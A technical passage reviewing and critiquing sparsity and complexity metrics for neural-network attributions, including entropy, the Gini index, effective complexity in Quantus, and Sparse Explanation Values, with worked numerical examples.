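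Evaluators can also distort the faithfulness scores if they prepare the attributions once and compute every metric from the result. *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, a guide to the evaluation toolkit Quantus, warns that normalising attributions or taking their absolute values can skew the faithfulness correlation. For the model f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄, taking the absolute values of the exact attribution (4, 3, −2, −1) lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.88 but leaves the complexity at 1.28.

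### Heatmap entropy and file size

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) scored the complexity of heatmaps before Bhatt and colleagues proposed their formula. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, they argued that a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts of an image, and should therefore be as sparse and non-random as possible. They measured this by the heatmap's image entropy and its compressed file size. Both measures supplemented their main test, a deletion test that replaced small regions of the image with random pixels.

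They compared gradient saliency, LRP and deconvolution, a method that runs a network's operations backwards from the output to the pixels. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, the average file sizes in kilobytes were:

| Dataset | Format | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
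| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP also did best in the deletion test, followed by deconvolution and then gradient saliency, so the least complex heatmaps were the most faithful. This is suggestive, but three methods can be ranked in only six ways, and two of the three datasets used the same classifier.

Samek and colleagues computed a different entropy from the one in Bhatt and colleagues' formula. They used a standard MATLAB function that counts how many pixels have each grey level and takes the entropy of that histogram, in bits. A heatmap in which every pixel is equally bright gets the best possible histogram entropy, 0, because it has only one grey level, but the worst possible complexity, ln d, because its fractional contributions are all equal. Histogram entropy is also the same for a map with one bright pixel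 as for a map with one dark pixel. With four pixels, (10, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10, 0) both score 0.81 bits, while their complexity scores are 0 and 1.10.

The results of Myana and colleagues show the same conflict on real networks. On ResNet101, Guided Integrated Gradients had a histogram entropy of 4.60 bits, compared with 6.68 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Guided Integrated Gradients was therefore much simpler by histogram entropy, but it was slightly more complex by the entropy of fractional contributions, at 0.9980 compared with 0.9968. The two measures gave these opposite rankings on all six classifiers.

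File size depends on the positions of the pixels, which neither entropy takes into account. Images compress better when neighbouring pixels are alike, so scattering the bright pixels of a compact heatmap would enlarge the file and leave both entropies unchanged. The catalogue of evaluation metrics published by DFKI, a German AI research centre, nevertheless lists entropy and file size together as measures of an explanation's size.

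### Masks for graph networks

A graph neural network makes predictions from data in which items are linked, such as scientific papers that cite one another. To classify one paper, it combines that paper's features with those of its neighbours. An explanation of the prediction is usually a mask, which gives each neighbour or feature an importance value. Hard masks contain only ones and zeros, while soft masks can also contain any value in between.

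Earlier work measured the sparsity of a mask as the fraction of items it selected, which does not work for soft masks because they rarely contain exact zeros. In *Zorro*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) proposed entropy instead. They divide the mask values by their sum and compute the entropy, as Bhatt and colleagues do for attributions. They prove that this entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of items. For a hard mask that selects k items, the entropy is ln k, so the same formula works for hard and soft masks.

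*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) adopted this definition for a benchmark of explanation methods for graph networks. It calls the score sparsity, although a lower score means a sparser mask. With the APPNP model on Cora, a network of linked papers, the two methods that return hard masks scored 1.48 and 1.99, while the five that return soft masks scored between 2.31 and 2.51. If the logarithm is natural, this is roughly the difference between selecting four to seven papers and spreading the weight evenly over ten to twelve.

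Rathee and colleagues infer from the higher scores that the soft masks were nearly uniform. The scores alone do not establish this, because the maximum possible score depends on the number of neighbours. A score of 2.5 would be close to the maximum for a paper with 13 neighbours but only about 64% of the maximum for one with 50. Funke and colleagues had proposed entropy for comparing explanations of the same input, where the maximum is fixed. That condition holds when methods are compared on the same set of papers, but not when scores are compared across datasets.

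## Sparseness as a Gini index

Entropy effectively measures how many features carry the attribution, while the Gini index reflects the proportion that carry little or none. The two scores can therefore give conflicting results for padded images, encoded tables and enlarged heatmaps.

The Gini index of income inequality is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has all of it. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied the index to the absolute values of attributions to measure sparseness. Higher scores are better, unlike with entropy. The toolkits Quantus and Xplique include the metric and credit it to them.

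### Computing the index

Sort the d absolute attributions from smallest to largest and call the k-th value v₍ₖ₎. The index is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ vⱼ) × (d − k + ½) / d

The first factor is the fractional contribution used for entropy. The second is a weight that falls as the rank rises. On the worked example:

| Rank k | Attribution | Fractional contribution | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
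| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.0875 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.1250 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.1125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | | 0.3750 |

The score is 1 − 2 × 0.375, or 0.25. Four equal contributions score 0, and (10, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.75.

That 0.75 is the highest possible score for four features. When one of d features holds all the attribution, only the top rank counts, its weight is 1/(2d), and the index is 1 − 1/d. The maximum is therefore 0.99 for 100 features and 0.99998 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Chalasani and colleagues give the maximum as exactly 1. The difference is negligible for images but large for a table with four columns.

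If k of d features share the attribution equally and the rest have none, the index is 1 − k/d. Three equal features out of four would therefore score 0.25. A score of 0.9 could mean one feature out of ten or about 5,000 pixels out of 50,176.

The index is also more sensitive than entropy to moderate concentration. The attribution (7, 1, 1, 1) has a Gini index of 0.45, which is 60% of the way from the most even attribution to the most concentrated one. Its entropy of 0.94 is only about a third of the way between those extremes.

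### The area under a curve

Economists usually draw the index as a graph called the Lorenz curve. It shows the share of the total attribution reached as features are added one at a time, starting from the smallest. In the worked example, the shares are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Equal contributions would give a straight diagonal, and the more concentrated the attribution, the further the curve falls below it.

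The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.375, so the index is 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. (Chalasani and colleagues leave out the doubling in their description of the graph, although their formula is correct.)

The deletion test on the same model also gave an area of 0.375, because its outputs (10, 6, 3, 1 and 0) trace the Lorenz curve backwards. For any linear model whose exact attributions are all positive, the deletion area equals (1 − G)/2. A prediction that really depends on few features will therefore do well on both sparseness and deletion, so the two scores can be correlated across predictions even when every attribution is exactly right.

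### Six tests for a measure of sparsity

The usual argument for the Gini index comes from signal processing, where researchers want to describe a signal with a few large coefficients. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) sets out six properties that a sparsity measure should have. The first four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on income inequality.

- **Robin Hood:** taking from a larger value and giving to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
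- **Scaling:** multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every value lowers sparsity, unless the values were all equal.
- **Cloning:** combining the set of values with an identical copy changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one value is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding a value of zero raises sparsity.

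The worked example starts with a Gini index of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.28. Lower entropy means more concentration, so entropy should fall where the Gini index should rise.

| Test | Attribution after the change | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Scaling | (8, 6, 4, 2) | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Rising Tide | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| Cloning | (4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.25 | 1.97 |
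| Bill Gates | (100, 3, 2, 1) | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Babies | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 1.28 |

Entropy behaves as required on four tests and fails Cloning and Babies, the two that change the number of features.

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure passing Robin Hood and Scaling also passes Bill Gates, and that any measure passing Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also passes Babies. The worked example illustrates the second proof. By Cloning, five copies of (4, 3, 2, 1) have the same sparsity as one. Taking everything from one copy and dividing it among the other four, in proportion to what they already have, is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises sparsity. Scaling the result, which doesn't change its sparsity, gives four copies of (4, 3, 2, 1) and four zeros, or equivalently four copies of (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). By Cloning again, these have the same sparsity as a single (4, 3, 2, 1, 0), so adding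 one zero to (4, 3, 2, 1) raises its sparsity.

### How the measures compared

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures, and only the Gini index passed all six tests. The table gives their results for four of the measures. The last row gives results from the same tests for the entropy of fractional contributions, with its sign reversed so that higher means sparser.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
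|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hoyer measure | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Count of zeros | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Entropy of squared values | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Entropy of fractional contributions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Counting zeros is the oldest way to define sparsity and the least useful for attributions, because it treats a weight of 0.0001 the same as a weight of 4. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) points out that real signals rarely contain exact zeros, and the same is true of most heatmaps.

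The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√d − Σ vᵢ / √(Σ vᵢ²)) / (√d − 1)

The Hoyer measure gives 0.17 for the worked example and 0.13 after cloning. Hurley and Rickard call the Cloning criterion "arguable" for some applications and note that the Hoyer measure does as well as the Gini index on these tests when the number of values is fixed. The number is fixed when researchers compare several attribution methods on the same images at the same resolution.

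Their result for entropy does not carry over to the attribution metric. They compute shares from squared values, and their printed formula fails Robin Hood only because it rises as values become more even, when a measure of sparseness should fall. They also mark it as failing Scaling, although its shares do not depend on scale.

Squaring causes a separate failure even with the sign reversed. Moving 0.4 from the second value of (10, 1, 0) to the third gives (10, 0.6, 0.4). This makes the attribution more even, and the entropy of its fractional contributions rises from 0.30 to 0.37. But the entropy of the squared shares falls from 0.056 to 0.036, because splitting the small value reduces its contribution to the sum of squares and so increases the largest feature's share.

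Later work found other measures that pass all six tests. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove this for their PQ Index in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, and credit Hurley and Rickard with a proof for a similar form. One version of the PQ Index is the Hoyer measure with √d in place of √d − 1 in the denominator. It gives 0.087 for the worked example both before and after cloning. With this change, the maximum depends on the number of features, as it does for the Gini index. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) describes another family of measures that passes all six tests.

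Entropy passes every test once it is subtracted from its maximum, ln d. Economists call the result the Theil index. It is 0.11 for the worked example, still 0.11 after cloning, and 0.80 after adding four zeros. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (2022) reports a similar result for a measure called negative entropy, except that the measure fails Babies in the paper's text and Bill Gates in its table. It passes the first four tests in both places, so by Hurley and Rickard's theorems it must also pass Babies and Bill Gates.

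Passing the six tests is therefore a weak reason to prefer the Gini index to an entropy-based score. The Gini index differs from the complexity metric of Bhatt and colleagues in how it treats the number of features.

### Adding features that contribute nothing

Adding four features with zero attribution turns the worked example into (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.625, while the entropy stays at 1.28. In general, padding with zeros multiplies 1 − G by the old number of features divided by the new number, which here gives 0.75 × 4/8 = 0.375.

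Adding a black border to an image can raise the Gini index even when the model uses the same pixels as before. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. A border that doubled the image's height and width without affecting the attributions inside it would raise a Gini index of 0.60 to 0.90.

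Many datasets have such padding. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most of each image is black. Chalasani and colleagues show four Integrated Gradients heatmaps for MNIST from a model with ordinary training, with Gini indices from 0.81 to 0.93. Their four examples for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, range from 0.55 to 0.64. Because the index varies between datasets in this way, they report only how much a change in training raises it on the same dataset.

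Improvements are not comparable across datasets either, because padding shrinks them. The border that raises a Gini index of 0.60 to 0.90 also raises one of 0.68 to 0.92, so an improvement of 0.08 shrinks to 0.02.

Tables have the same problem when they contain categories. One-hot encoding replaces a feature such as colour with a separate column for each possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies. The Mushroom dataset that Chalasani and colleagues used has 22 categorical features, which become 120 columns. For any one mushroom, 98 of those columns contain a zero, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives them no attribution. If the attribution were split equally among the 22 features, its Gini index would still be 1 − 22/120, or 0.82. Its entropy would be ln 22 with or without the encoding. Adding up the attributions for each original feature's columns before scoring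 brings the Gini index to 0.

Near-zero attributions can make an explanation more complex by entropy but sparser by the Gini index. Adding 1,000 irrelevant inputs with a noisy attribution of 0.01 each to the worked example raises its entropy from 1.28 to 4.79 and its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.50. If the 1,000 values were exactly zero, the Gini index would be 0.997. Noise therefore lowers the index, but only in comparison with a clean attribution over the same inputs.

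### Copying every feature

Duplicating every feature in the worked example splits each share in half. The Gini index stays at 0.25, but the entropy rises by ln 2, from 1.28 to 1.97, because a random draw now has twice as many possible outcomes.

Enlarging a heatmap copies its values in this way. Some methods compute importance on a coarse grid, perhaps 7 × 7, and stretch it to the size of the image. If each cell becomes a block of 32 × 32 identical pixels, the entropy rises by ln 1,024, or 6.93, although a viewer sees the same picture. Even after dividing by ln d, a grid at half its maximum entropy would score 0.50 before enlargement and 0.82 afterwards. The Gini index would stay the same, apart from small changes if the software blends neighbouring cells.

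The Gini index therefore gives the more sensible answer for heatmaps, but it is less clear which measure suits a table. If a dataset lists every measurement in both metric and imperial units, and the attribution method splits the credit evenly between the copies, a reader has twice as many entries to go through. Entropy increases in this case, while the Gini index stays the same.

### Disagreements at the same length

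The two metrics can also rank attributions differently when the number of features is the same. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) sets out matching axioms for both kinds of measure, under which evening out the values can never raise sparsity or lower entropy. The Gini index and entropy therefore rank two attributions the same way if Robin Hood transfers can turn one into the other, but many pairs of attributions are not related in this way.

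The worked example with six zeros added, (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), has a higher Gini index than an attribution of 7.3 for one feature and 0.3 for each of nine others (0.70 against 0.63), but it also has a higher entropy (1.28 against 1.18). The attribution with six unused features is therefore more concentrated by the Gini index, but the one with a dominant feature is more concentrated by entropy. Which explanation is better depends on what the model does and what the reader needs.

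### A sparsity score for time series

In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) needed a score that could compare explanations of different lengths. They explain a model trained on ordinary time series in terms of other representations, such as the frequencies that make up a signal. Explaining a prediction about an engine recording might take hundreds of time steps but only a few frequencies.

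They object that entropy has no fixed upper limit, that many tiny values add up in a long series, and that two important inputs score the same among 50 as among 5,000. They ask for a score between 0 and 1 that gives 0 to a uniform attribution and 1 to an attribution with a single non-zero value, and that rises when an explanation gains zeros. Their formula first applies min–max rescaling, so that the attributions Eᵢ run from 0 to 1, and then averages how far they fall short of the maximum:

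sparsity = ( Σᵢ (1 − Eᵢ) / (n − 1) )^β

Here n is the number of inputs and β is a constant greater than 1. The worked example becomes (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), which gives 0.67 before the exponent is applied.

Rezaei and Liu introduced the exponent because most attributions in their experiments were fairly sparse, and nearly all methods would otherwise have scored between 0.90 and 1. With β = 10, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.35 and 0.99 becomes 0.90. The exponent keeps the order of individual explanations but can change the order of averages. A method that scores 0.95 on two inputs has a higher average than one that scores 0.90 and 0.99 (0.950 against 0.945), but its average is lower once each score is raised to the tenth power (0.60 against 0.63).

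In their example of a disagreement with entropy, a DeepLIFT explanation of an electricity-use recording had an entropy of 3.50 over time and 3.35 over frequencies, so the frequency version is simpler by entropy. Their score was 0.80 over time and 0.40 over frequencies, which makes the time version simpler. The time version had twice as many inputs, so its maximum entropy was 0.69 higher. Subtracting each entropy from its maximum would also have ranked the time version as simpler, so correcting for length is enough to explain the disagreement.

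The min–max step creates a worse problem than the ones it solves. An attribution of (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, but (1.01, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores a perfect 1, although the Gini index of the original values is 0.002. The score fails Rising Tide because rescaling removes any constant added to every value, and it fails Robin Hood because a transfer between two middle values doesn't change the score. It can also fail the requirement about zeros. Adding a zero to the worked example lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.63, because the smallest original value no longer becomes 0. The formula is safer on long attributions that already contain values at or near zero, which Rezaei and Liu say is the usual case.

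They also report the score only for explanations that pass a faithfulness check, in which removing the important inputs must change the model's prediction in at least half of the cases. Most of LIME's explanations failed this check. Without it, LIME would often have received excellent scores because it selected only a few inputs on most datasets.

### Do tests for wealth suit explanations?

Hurley and Rickard justify Cloning by imagining values drawn at random from a distribution. As the sample grows, its measured sparsity should approach a stable value. Pixels fit this assumption fairly well, since a higher resolution gives more samples of the same scene. The columns of a loan application don't fit it, because income, age and debt are not a random sample from a larger population of features, and doubling their number would change the explanation.

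The Babies property, like dividing entropy by ln d, raises the question of whether to count unused inputs. A person with no money is still part of a population's inequality, but an unused input may be only a black pixel or an empty column. Counting such inputs makes sense if the score is meant to show how selective the model was, but not if the concern is readers' limited attention.

By Hurley and Rickard's second theorem, any measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling and is unchanged when a heatmap is enlarged must also score a padded heatmap as sparser. An evaluator who accepts the enlargement test but rejects the padding test must therefore give up Robin Hood or Scaling, which are more basic. The practical remedy is to standardize the inputs before scoring by cropping borders, merging encoded columns and comparing heatmaps at the same resolution.

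In signal processing, engineers can also check whether a few coefficients reproduce the original recording, and so whether a sparser description has lost anything. Attribution has no equivalent check. The sum of an attribution may match the model's output, but many different attributions have the same sum. Quantus describes its sparseness metric as requiring that truly predictive features contribute significantly and irrelevant ones negligibly. The Gini index cannot check this because, like entropy, it gives the exact attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) and its reverse the same score.

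## Counting how many features a prediction needs

A feature count is easier to interpret than an entropy or a Gini index. Counting from the attribution alone is quickest, but it gives the same result for the exact attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) and its reverse, (1, 2, 3, 4). The alternative is to run the model on part of the input and count how many features it needs to reach roughly the same prediction. A poor ranking then produces a higher count.

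### Counts from the attribution alone

The simplest count is the number of non-zero attributions, but few attributions from real networks are exactly zero. Counting only attributions above a threshold also excludes the small ones. In the worked example, a threshold of 1.5 leaves three features and 2.5 leaves two. Dividing every attribution by 100 would leave none at either threshold, so the threshold should be relative, such as a percentage of the largest attribution. DFKI's catalogue lists five papers that count features above a threshold.

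One of them, by Warnecke and colleagues, also introduced a score called mass around zero, which covers all thresholds at once. It scales the absolute attributions to a maximum of 1 and finds, for each threshold r between 0 and 1, the share of features with a scaled value of at most r. The score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against r. In a sparse attribution most features lie near zero, so the curve rises steeply at the start and the score is higher.

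Dividing the worked example by its largest value gives (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25). The share is 0 for thresholds below 0.25, then rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in equal steps, so the area is 0.375. A feature with a scaled value v counts towards the share at every threshold from v to 1, which gives a simple formula:

area = 1 − (average absolute attribution) / (largest absolute attribution)

The score therefore ignores how the smaller values differ from one another. For example, (4, 2, 2, 2) also scores 0.375.

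### Malicious domain names

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) used mass around zero to help choose explanation methods for classifiers that detect malicious domain names. Some malware generates many pseudo-random domain names and tries them one by one until it reaches the attacker's server. The classifier reads a name character by character and either labels it benign or assigns it to one of 106 generating algorithms. An attribution gives each character a score.

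Drichel and Meyer compared 20 methods on about 1.2 million names, averaging the results over four trained networks. They measured fidelity with a deletion test on the ten top-ranked characters, in which a smaller area under the curve is better. They removed characters in two ways because each has a drawback. Deleting a character also shortens the name, which may itself affect the classifier's output, while replacing it with a padding symbol produces names unlike any in the training data.

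They then multiplied sparsity by one minus the fidelity area, on the grounds that sparsity is useful only if the attribution has found the right features. Five of the 20 methods scored as follows:

| Method | Sparsity | Fidelity area (deleted) | Fidelity area (replaced) | Combined (deleted) | Combined (replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.791 | 0.198 | 0.392 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
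| Integrated Gradients | 0.751 | 0.128 | 0.259 | 0.655 | 0.557 |
| Gradient times input | 0.733 | 0.140 | 0.287 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.690 | 0.165 | 0.285 | 0.576 | 0.493 |
| LRP, z-plus | 0.599 | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.506 | 0.463 |

The LRP variant in the first row, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, was the sparsest of all 20 methods, but it ranked 17th on fidelity when characters were deleted and 18th when they were replaced. Integrated Gradients had the best combined score in both tests. Drichel and Meyer also found that the sparsest method occasionally failed by highlighting only characters that counted against a prediction, even though the classifier was very confident in that prediction.

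The combined score is a fairly weak safeguard against methods that are sparse but score poorly on fidelity. Sparsity varied more between methods (0.57 to 0.79) than one minus the fidelity area did with deletion (0.74 to 0.87), so it had more influence on the product. With deletion, the sparsest method came third on the combined score despite ranking 17th on fidelity.

A direct test on the classifier gave much clearer evidence. Many explanations of benign names highlighted the prefix "www.", so Drichel and Meyer added it to malicious names that simpler benign-or-malicious classifiers had caught. Adding these four characters made an average of 434,916 of the 585,907 names, or 74%, pass as benign.

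### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez build a test on the model into the count itself. To compute effective complexity, rank the features by absolute attribution, hold the top k at their actual values and let the others vary. Then measure the average loss between the original prediction and the new ones. Effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps this loss below a chosen tolerance ε:

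k* = smallest k such that E[ loss( f(x), f(top k fixed, others varying) ) ] < ε

A simplified version, which sets the dropped features to zero and uses squared error as the loss, gives these results on the worked example:

| Features kept | Output, correct ranking | Squared error | Output, reversed ranking | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 49 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
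| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 10, the correct ranking needs two features and the reversed ranking needs all four. Entropy and the Gini index cannot distinguish these two attributions.

The difference between the rankings depends on the tolerance. At 100, both need only one feature, and at 0.5, both need all four. An effective complexity value means little unless it is reported with the tolerance and the loss.

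The original definition averages over possible values of the dropped features instead of setting them to zero, which can change the count. Suppose each dropped feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Keeping x₁ and x₂ then gives an average squared error of 3.5, and keeping x₁ alone gives 12.5, so the correct ranking still needs two features at a tolerance of 10. But the reversed ranking now needs only three, because dropping x₁ alone gives an average squared error of 8. Evaluators must also decide whether to draw the dropped values independently of the features they keep. Independent draws can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

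Like the deletion and insertion tests, effective complexity uses only the ranking of features, so making an attribution more concentrated does not improve the score. But it also cannot detect when an attribution ranks features correctly and assigns them the wrong values.

The model also sets a minimum score. In the worked example, no single feature keeps the error below 10, so every ranking scores at least 2, and the reversed ranking needs two extra features only because it orders the features badly. On a real network the minimum is usually unknown, so a high score may mean that the prediction depends on many features or that the attribution ranks them badly.

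### Effective complexity in two experiments

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first tested the metric on a formula with six inputs, two of which have no effect:

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

They compared three attribution methods with random attributions as explanations of the output at one point. They measured faithfulness by monotonicity, the rank correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and the average error from not knowing that feature's value.

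| Method | Non-zero attributions | Monotonicity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 4 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 0.12 | 6 |

The three real methods have the same number of non-zero attributions, but Integrated Gradients has a higher effective complexity because it ranks x₀ below x₂ and x₃. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez consider this ranking wrong because x₀ is part of the much larger exponential term. At the chosen point, x₃ is 0.99, so the two terms containing x₂ nearly cancel. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez approximate the remainder as 0.01x₂, which holds only when x₂ is small. The remainder reaches about 0.17 as x₂ approaches 1, but this is still small compared with the exponential term, about 1.37.

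The second experiment used a network that sorts news stories by topic with 89% accuracy. The researchers explained its prediction for one 25-word excerpt, about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea who denied breaching Zimbabwe's security laws. For each method, they then kept the words counted in its effective complexity, replaced the rest with random words and recorded how often the predicted topic stayed the same.

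| Method | Non-zero attributions | Monotonicity | Effective complexity | Topic unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 25 | 0.00 | 17 | 77% |
| Gradient times input | 25 | 0.35 | 13 | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25 | 0.20 | 6 | 76% |

Integrated Gradients preserved the topic about as often with six words as gradient saliency did with 17. The words it kept included "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching". Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez think its low monotonicity suggests that it found a good group of words without accurately measuring the importance of each one.

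The replacement test is only partly independent evidence. Each method keeps as many words as it needs to meet the tolerance, so the definition should produce similar success rates. The topic also changed in about a quarter of the altered excerpts, so the six words were not always enough. Integrated Gradients was the worst of the three methods on the formula but the best on the excerpt, and one formula and one excerpt are too few to rank them.

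### The version in Quantus

The Quantus toolkit has a metric called Effective Complexity, credited to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, but it appears to differ from theirs. An early description of the toolkit on PyPI, the Python package index, defines the metric as the number of absolute attributions that exceed a threshold, a calculation that does not involve the model.

The output in *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* fits this description. The tutorial scores gradient saliency on 20 images of 224 × 224 pixels. The setting, which is called a threshold in the accompanying warning, is 0.00001. Nineteen images score 50,176, the total number of pixels in each image, and the other scores 50,175.

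A very strict tolerance would also raise the original metric, but probably not this far. With squared error, the score would reach 50,176 only if varying the lowest-ranked pixel alone typically changed the output by about 0.003 or more, which is hard to believe for 19 images out of 20. A threshold count reaches 50,176 whenever every pixel has at least a tiny gradient, which is normal for this method.

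A low count is not evidence that the prediction would stay the same without the other features. With a threshold of 60% of the largest attribution, (4, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4) both score 2. The first counts x₁ and x₂, which contribute 7 of the model's output of 10, while the second counts x₃ and x₄, which contribute only 3.

At the tutorial's threshold, the count mainly shows which methods produce exact zeros, as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline often do. Among attributions without zeros, the count does not reflect large differences in concentration. For example, the Gini index of gradient saliency ranges from 0.39 to 0.50 in the same tutorial.

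According to the tutorial, the effective complexity score is also sensitive to whether attributions are rescaled. Quantus's rescaling option, which is on by default in its sparseness metric, divides attributions by their largest value. Without rescaling, a method or model with smaller gradients would get a lower count even if its attributions were no more concentrated.

Studies that use the toolkit should therefore state the threshold and the rescaling. Unless they also describe running the model with features varied, their "effective complexity" is best read as a count of features whose attributions exceed the threshold, which is not comparable with the scores of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez.

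### Changes that reverse a decision

Effective complexity can be high simply because the features are ranked poorly. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid rankings and search for the smallest set of features that changes a yes-or-no decision. They call the size of this set the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV).

In the simplest example, a bank's model turns down an applicant for a large loan because the applicant has no credit history. The applicant has a job, a bank account and no criminal record. Adding a credit history alone would change the decision, so the SEV is 1, however many features the model has.

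The calculation compares the applicant with a reference that receives the opposite decision. The reference can be, for example, the population average or median for each feature. SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts how many features must change to the applicant's values before the reference gets the same decision as the applicant. SEV⁻ starts from the applicant and counts how many features must change to the reference's values before the applicant's decision changes.

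A second loan example shows why SEV⁺ and SEV⁻ can differ. The applicant rents, wants more than $10,000 and has only a high-school education, and the model rates the loan as high-risk. The reference has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree, and the model rates it as low-risk. Giving the reference the larger loan makes it high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But a smaller loan alone would not make the applicant low-risk, because the model also rates anyone who rents and has only a high-school education as high-risk. The applicant needs a smaller loan and either a mortgage or a degree, so SEV⁻ is 2. A single list of attributions cannot express this choice between a mortgage and a degree.

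SEV also depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the worked example says yes when its output of 10 exceeds some cut-off, with zeros as the reference:

| Cut-off | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8.5 | 3 | 1 |

The model's output and its exact attribution, (4, 3, 2, 1), are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 8.5, the decision is fairly close, and removing x₁ alone reverses it. With a cut-off of 0.5, any one feature is enough for a yes, so reversing the decision requires removing all four. A SEV of 1 therefore does not mean that the model used only one feature.

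With p features, there are 2ᵖ ways to mix the applicant's values with the reference's, which is over a million for 20 features. Sun, Chen and colleagues shorten the search by trying single changes first, then pairs and so on, and suggest stopping at five to seven changes. They report that SEVs are usually very low for most common types of model, even without special training, and that the search generally takes milliseconds. A bank can also exclude features that an applicant cannot change, such as age. This restriction can raise SEV⁻ but never lower it.

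Other methods that look for a change in the decision often choose the smallest overall adjustment, which can mean altering many features slightly. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare applicants with a typical reference. As their reason, they cite experiments by Delaney and colleagues in which people who were asked for examples that would get a different decision produced clear members of the other class rather than borderline cases.

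Sun, Chen and colleagues call the resulting explanations completely faithful. This is true in that anyone can confirm the change of decision by running the model, but the explanation applies only to the chosen reference. Mixing values from two sources can also create an unrealistic applicant, an objection that also applies to other removal tests.

### Faithfulness at every size

A tolerance or a decision cut-off reduces the relation between an explanation's size and its faithfulness to one number, while an insertion curve shows the faithfulness at every size. In the worked example, the top one, two, three and four features recover 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the output. Adding the features in reverse order recovers 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. A reader can choose a tolerance after seeing these curves.

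Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used such curves to find how many neurons a language model needs for a simple grammatical task. They applied the same procedure to neurons instead of inputs, ranking them by attribution, keeping the top k and checking how much of the behaviour remained. Researchers call the components they keep a circuit.

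The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The sentences followed four templates:

| Template | Example | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
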